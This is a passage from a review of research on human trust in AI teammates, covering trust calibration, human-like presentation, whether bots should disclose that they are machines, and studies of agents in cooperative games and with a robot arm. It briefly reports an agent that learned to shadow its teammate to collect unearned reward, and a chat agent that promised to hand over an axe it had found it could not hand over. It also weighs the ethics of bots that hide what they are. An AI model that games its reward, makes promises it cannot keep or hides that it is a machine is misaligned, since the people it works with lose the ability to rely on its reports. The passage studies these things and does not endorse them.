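An estimated 61% of the variation among results for trust shown in behaviour, and 77% for reported trust, reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (the *I*² statistic). Zhou and colleagues looked for features of the studies that could explain this variation, but found none with a robust effect on trust. The task may be such a feature, since people entrusted slightly more coins to a declared robot but had less faith in the intentions of an imaginary AI colleague.

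The gap in prosocial behaviour is consistent with people trusting a machine but still treating it less generously than a human. This may help explain why people cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma when they are told their partner is a bot.

The lower competence ratings are harder to reconcile with the idea that people see machines as precise and reliable. Appearance seems to affect these ratings, because the gap was significant only in studies where the agent and the human looked different.

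### A human face on a declared AI

Appearance may affect trust even when nobody is deceived. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people guided aircraft to safety with advice from several AI teammates, all with the same error rates. Some teammates appeared as a man with "AI" on his shirt and greeted the participant aloud. The others had a machine-like picture and were silent. The odds of people accepting advice were about a third lower with the machine-like teammates. This difference was statistically significant, but the analysis overstated the strength of the evidence by treating 8,195 decisions as independent when only 31 people made them.

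Jung, Dong and Lee (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Variations in Human Trust in Human-like Machines*, found that making agents seem more human did not increase people's trust in them. In this small study, 15 people supervised agents that chose between safer and riskier bets, and were asked to overrule them when necessary. Agents with a human face and voice got an average human-likeness rating of 3.1, compared with 1.6 for those with a robot's face and beeps. Both kinds got an average trust rating of 3.0, and people overruled them about equally often.

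### When is trust too high?

*Trust calibration*, in Lee and See's sense, fails when, for example, a person trusts an agent more than its abilities justify. Ideally, a person with well-calibrated trust also knows when a generally good agent is likely to be wrong.

Suppose an agent gives 100 suggestions, 60 of them right, and two people each accept 60. One picks at random and accepts about 36 right suggestions and 24 wrong ones. The other has learned where the agent tends to fail, so she accepts 52 right and 8 wrong. They rely on the agent equally often, but only the second person's trust is well calibrated in this sense.

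Israelsen and Ahmed recommend calibrating what people do with an agent rather than how much trust they report.

Bailey (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, tested whether a human-like manner interferes with calibration. The 44 participants worked out where photographs were taken, with suggestions from an AI teammate and a human teammate. Both teammates' answers came from a script. The AI was either a warm, chatty character called Pixie or a plain technical system, and was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The human teammate was right 30% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after every photograph, so they could learn how reliable each teammate was.

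They also rated whose answer had influenced them more, from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI. The average ratings were:

| AI teammate | Right 90% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 77 | 62 |
| Human-like | 69 | 65 |

The plain AI had much less influence when it was unreliable (p = .003), but the human-like AI had only slightly less (p = .79). Participants' trust ratings at the end showed the same pattern, with unreliability lowering trust in the plain AI by about 1.5 points (p = .003) and in the human-like one by about 0.5 (p = .65). People apparently adjusted their trust to reliability less when the AI seemed human.

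Bailey warns that human-like cues can lead people to trust an unreliable AI too much. The concern is reasonable, but the results don't establish that they do. The two unreliable AIs did not differ significantly in influence (p = .73), and each version had only 11 participants.

It is also doubtful that anyone trusted the unreliable AI too much. A person who always copied its answer would have been right 60% of the time, while participants were right 54% of the time with the human-like version and 46% with the plain version. Both groups would probably have done better by relying on the AI more. An experiment could show excessive trust only if the AI were worse than the alternatives, such as the participant's own judgement.

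### Should people know?

The main argument for telling people that their partner is a program is that they should have a say in a decision that affects them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that letting machines hide what they are without people's consent would violate autonomy, respect and dignity. Asking for consent at the time of the interaction would reveal that the partner is a machine, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that allowed such deception.

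The researchers compare hiding that a partner is a bot to blind orchestra auditions, where a screen hides the musician from the jury. Jurors can accept not knowing who is playing because it leads to fairer and better choices. But they know the screen is there, while a person who mistakes a bot for a human doesn't know that anything is hidden. The researchers acknowledge that hidden bots are ethically harder to justify.

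In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the study by calling for a default right to know whether a partner is human, at least where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He argued that human contact has benefits that are hard to measure and that developers focused mainly on efficiency could easily overlook.

Disclosure also has the practical advantage of making trust easier to calibrate. Someone who believes a program is human will expect human mistakes, so she may miss the ones that programs make.

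The harm from disclosing that a partner is an AI seems to depend on the task. It was substantial in the prisoner's dilemma, where players who cooperated more also tended to earn more. But the label made almost no difference to cooperation in coin entrustment or to contributions in the four-player game. In the chess and truss tasks, hiding the AI's identity would have made people less willing to accept its decisions, with no significant gain in performance. Research from Carnegie Mellon University therefore cautions against such deception.

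### Would a label matter with a deep reinforcement learning agent?

None of these experiments provides clear evidence about deep reinforcement learning agents. S++ learns by reinforcement, but the researchers don't describe it as deep reinforcement learning. The coin-entrustment and four-player games used simple hand-written rules, Bailey's teammates followed a script, and the colleague in Georganta and Ulfert's study was hypothetical. The university's summary of the chess and truss experiments doesn't mention deep reinforcement learning either. Most agents in the meta-analysis used rules, traditional machine learning or a hidden human operator.

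Some of the Hanabi studies used deep reinforcement learning agents, but they didn't compare labels. Hu and colleagues hid every partner's identity in their blind experiment, and Attig and colleagues revealed it to everyone before the ratings.

In Hanabi, labeling a partner as human or AI could change how people interpret hints as well as how they feel about the partner. A player who thinks her partner is human will probably take a red hint to mean she should play the card. If she knows it is a program trained with copies of itself, she may wait for more information. The "human" label would then help with an agent that follows human conventions, but could make the team lose lives with one that uses red hints differently. To test this, researchers could introduce both kinds of agent as human to some players and as AI to others, then record which hints people act on.

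## Do the findings hold for robots, larger teams and partners that use language?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who each played a few short rounds of a simulated cooking game or a card game with one silent partner. This setup is convenient for researchers but leaves out much of what people do together. Two people carrying a sofa have to adjust to each other's grip and speed, members of a larger team have other partners to rely on, and most human teams talk.

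### Carrying heavy objects

In Overcooked, a cook passes an onion by putting it down on a counter. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a moving job in which handing something over is much harder. Two players push, turn and carry objects into a goal area, and the objects slide and get stuck as real ones would. One player can move a small object, but a large one needs both, and they have to pull in compatible directions to get it round a corner.

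The researchers recorded over 1,000 games played by pairs of students and trained two kinds of agent on recordings of people. One copied human movements using a *diffusion policy*, a network that refines random numbers step by step into a sequence of actions. The other, BASS, used the same method to propose four actions. It then predicted the partner's next move, estimated where the objects would end up with each action, and chose the action that brought them closest to the goal.

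When 32 people played with both agents, they completed 39% of the task with the plain copy and 65% with BASS, with larger objects counted double. The copy often held on to an object instead of handing it over, or went to fetch something small while the person struggled with something heavy. This supports Carroll and colleagues' finding that an agent built entirely from human play can still be a poor partner.

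Participants also rated how human-like and helpful each agent was, and whether they would like to work with it again. Kang and colleagues report that people found BASS significantly more helpful and better at working with different objects (p = .017). They don't discuss the ratings of human-likeness or willingness to collaborate, so it is unclear whether BASS also scored higher on these. The study also can't show whether learning from human data makes people like an agent more, because both agents did so.

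Self-taught agents did badly in this task, although the researchers tested them only with simulated partners. People had rated CoMeDi highest for trust and human-likeness in one Overcooked kitchen, but with models of people it had not trained with, it completed only 38% of one map and 26% of another in this task. BASS completed 71% and 39%. Kang and colleagues explain that self-taught agents learned reliably here only if they received frequent rewards for progress. With these rewards, CoMeDi's practice partners learned to move in much the same way, even when they chose different routes.

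This is a good reason to doubt that training without human data, which succeeded in Overcooked, will also work for physical tasks. However, the test favoured BASS because both BASS and the simulated partners had learned from recordings of people doing this task. The test also covered only two of the twelve maps.

The self-taught agents behaved visibly differently from people. On one map, people often moved two small objects first and then carried a medium-sized one together. Agents trained by MAPPO, a common deep reinforcement learning method for teams, usually went straight for the nearest medium-sized object. Whichever agent was second to grab one would then abandon its plan and help the first. Two copies of an agent that imitated people sometimes began the same game with different plans, because some people had started with the small objects and others with the medium-sized ones.

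### Learning alongside a robot arm

Unlike an agent in a simulation, a robot arm might hurt someone. In *Enhancing team performance with transfer learning during real-world human-robot collaborative learning* (2022), 17 people each shared control of a real robot arm with a deep reinforcement learning agent. The arm pointed a laser at a table. The person used a keyboard to move the red dot towards or away from themselves, and the agent moved it left or right. Each pair had 30 seconds to bring the dot to the centre of a square and slow it down. This is difficult because the controls change the dot's acceleration, so it keeps moving after the person stops pressing a key.

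Each team played 150 games, and the agent learned from them as it played. For about half the participants, the learning agent also used the policy of a second agent, which had already practised with one of the researchers, an expert with about ten hours' experience. The learning agent used this policy for about 70% of its choices in the first training game, and less and less in later ones. In the test games, it used only what it had learned itself.

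By the end, teams with the expert-trained help won almost every test game, while the other teams won fewer than two in ten. The researchers left one team without help out of the comparison because they considered it an outlier; it had won 25 of its first 40 test games. Leaving it out makes the group without help look somewhat worse than it was, but not by enough to explain the gap.

Another version of the paper, *Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022), reports that people with the more successful agent rated the teamwork as more fluent (p = .018) and the robot as a better teammate (p = .008). They did not trust the robot significantly more. Both groups were neutral or negative about trusting it, and trust had the lowest ratings of any scale.

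This weakens the idea that people will trust any agent that plays well. It also fits the results for TALENTS, which scored higher than GAMMA but was not clearly trusted more. But with eight people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one and a half standard deviations. Both groups also played their first ten games with an agent that moved at random, which may have lowered their trust, and the researchers measured trust only once, at the end.

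All the participants were completely confident that the robot would not hit them, and with good reason, since its controls kept it inside the square and the experimenter had a stop button. They could evidently feel safe beside the robot without trusting it to do the right thing at the right time. Researchers who ask only whether people "trust" a robot could easily confuse the two.

The agent that helped had learned by practising with a skilled person, not by copying that person's movements. The study therefore doesn't show how learning from human demonstrations affects trust, unlike Bliek and colleagues' wire-loop experiment.

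### One person and four agents

Honor of Kings is a commercial video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. More of them chose a high personal performance score than winning. An agent that maximises the team's chance of victory may therefore neglect what its human teammate cares about most.

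The researchers started with Wukong, a deep reinforcement learning agent that plays to win, and trained it further to help human teammates reach their own goals, such as a high personal score, more resources or impressive moments. In training, a model of human play served as the teammate. At first the researchers rewarded the agent whenever this teammate did well. The agent could therefore be rewarded for things the teammate had achieved alone, and it learned to follow the teammate around for the whole game. It won so rarely that the researchers didn't test it with people.

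Their solution was to reward only the difference the agent made. The gain from an action *a* in a situation *s* is

Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V₀(s),

where G is the teammate's future reward from her own goals and V₀(s) is what she could expect with the original Wukong agents. Suppose she would normally earn 5 points from this situation. If the agent protects her and she can expect 7, the gain is 2. If it merely follows her and she can still expect only 5, the gain is zero. The training encouraged actions with a positive gain while also rewarding the agent for playing to win.

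Each of the 30 players then played 20 games with four AI teammates, which were sometimes the original agents and sometimes the assisting ones. Half the players ranked in the top 1% and the rest in the top 30%. Nobody knew which type of agent they had. The main results were as follows, with ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Original agents, top 1% | Assisting agents, top 1% | Original agents, top 30% | Assisting agents, top 30% |
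| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 52% | 47% | 34% | 30% |
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

People clearly preferred the assisting agents, even though they earned an extra $2 for each win and won slightly less often with these agents. That drop in wins could be due to chance, but the win rate also fell slightly in simulated games. Players also thought that the agents built purely to win behaved less reasonably. One complained that those agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

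This strongly supports Mayer and colleagues' finding that people prefer considerate partners. The target-catching agents in that study followed hand-written rules, while these had learned by deep reinforcement learning and played a far more complicated game, but people liked similar behaviour in both. In one case that Gao and colleagues describe, the assisting agent left a monster for the player to defeat so that she could collect its resources, while the original agent competed with her for it. The instructions may have exaggerated the preference. They told all players that the agents would help them achieve their individual goals, so players could have judged the original agents more harshly for not helping.

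On the scale for overall preference, a 3 meant that the experience was close to playing with human teammates. The assisting agents scored around 4, so players seem to have liked them better than the human teammates they remembered. Nobody played with other people in the experiment, so this comparison relies on memory. The questionnaire also had no questions about trust or human-likeness. Still, players liked agents that were trained with a model of human play to be more helpful and weren't rewarded for acting like a person.

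### Two people and one agent

A second human changes the team in a different way, because the agent can now disrupt cooperation between the people. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) extended Overcooked to three cooks. Ten people played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent. Nobody was allowed to talk. The game moved on only after everyone had chosen an action, so the agents couldn't win approval just by being fast.

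The researchers' own agent, IBTS, learned without human data. They first trained teams of agents with a bonus for actions that make a teammate's useful next step more likely. For example, when an agent puts an onion on a counter, the predicted chance that one teammate will follow up might rise from 20% to 70%, a difference of 0.5. If the action doesn't affect the third cook, the average over both teammates is 0.25, and the bonus is proportional to that average.

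They then trained the final agent to steer its team towards the patterns of play that had worked best. A network compares recent play with that of the earlier teams and calculates

Q = Σ p(m)S(m),

where p(m) is how closely the play resembles team m and S(m) is how well that team scored, from 0 to 1. With two earlier teams that scored 0.4 and 0.9, play that resembles both equally gives a Q of 0.65. If it shifts to 80% resemblance to the better team, Q rises to 0.80, and the agent earns a bonus in proportion to the increase.

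Sheng and Paleja compared IBTS with GAMMA and with MEP, which trains an agent with a deliberately varied set of partners. They report that people scored significantly higher with IBTS in four of the twelve comparisons across three kitchens and two team sizes. In the three-cook version of Forced Coordination, for example, teams averaged 479 points with IBTS, 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. Deep reinforcement learning without human data can therefore produce a useful partner for two people as well as one, at least in some kitchens.

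In the three-player teams, however, people still trusted their AI teammates less than their human ones. Sheng and Paleja conclude that better performance alone doesn't close this gap. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant average difference in reported trust between human and artificial partners, but its studies compared partners that performed equally well. Sheng and Paleja did not match the agents' skill to the people's. Most of the human pairs also played in the same room, where they couldn't speak but could exchange a glance or a nod. The gap could come from unequal skill, from sharing a room, or simply from knowing which teammate was the program. The questionnaire covered fluency, trust, satisfaction and how fairly the team shared the work, but not human-likeness.

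### Partners that talk

An agent that can write messages can explain its intentions directly, whereas a player in Hanabi has to guess the purpose of a hint. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, had 27 people play a game with a language model that could act and chat. Each person and the model had to colour four boxes to match four others, using flowers, moss and other materials. Collecting some of these required an axe or a pickaxe, and each player had only one of the two.

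The instructions told the model to be "agentic and humanlike" and gave it a character, such as a friendly farmer or a formal princess. Participants mostly gave the experience good ratings. They liked that the agent stayed focused, took the initiative and described its plans. This fits the earlier evidence that people value a partner they can anticipate. But the study had no silent version of the agent for comparison and reports no significance tests, so it can't show how much the talking contributed.

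Some participants wanted the agent to be more human-like, and their examples were about conversation, such as understanding sarcasm and praising people less. These traits differ from the kinds of human-likeness that matter in a silent game. An agent could have either kind without the other. For example, it could converse naturally and still get in its partner's way.

An agent that talks can also raise expectations that its actions don't meet. In one session, a player asked the agent for its axe. The agent tried to put the axe down and found that the game didn't allow it, but soon afterwards it still promised to bring the axe over.

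A team that talks a lot about cooperation does not necessarily work well. Shaji and colleagues also tested three language models, each paired with a copy of itself. Qwen3-Coder asked questions and took account of what its partner was doing more often than the other two, but its teams finished only half their games within the 30-minute limit. MiniMax-M2 did these things much less and often repeated work its partner had already done, yet its teams finished 96% of their games. This supports Biswas and colleagues' warning that a good team result can hide a lack of cooperation.

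People played only with a third model, GLM-4.6, which finished 98% of games when paired with a copy of itself. It dates from September 2025, so players' complaints about slow replies and a poor grasp of the game may not apply to newer models. Because nobody played the same game with a deep reinforcement learning agent, the study doesn't show which kind of partner people would trust more.

Sheng and Paleja combined the two kinds of program in Overcooked, but they used the language model as a substitute for a person. They told GPT-5-mini to act as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic cook and had it play silently with their agents. IBTS had the best average score, as they had hoped, and GAMMA averaged 159 points to MEP's 134. With real people, however, MEP beat GAMMA in both kitchens for which the researchers give exact scores. The averages cover more kitchens, so the results don't directly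 contradict each other, but they are another reason to be cautious about replacing human participants with programs.

Other participants in the colour-matching study suggested presenting the agent as a pet instead of a human, so that people would expect less of it. This is the opposite of asking for a more human-like partner, but the same disappointment could explain both requests. A player who thinks of her partner as a farmer or a princess may expect it to know that it can't hand over an axe. If it looked like a dog, she might be pleased that it fetched the right flower. Shaji and colleagues did not test the idea, and if the pet wrote fluent messages about its plans, people might soon expect more of it.
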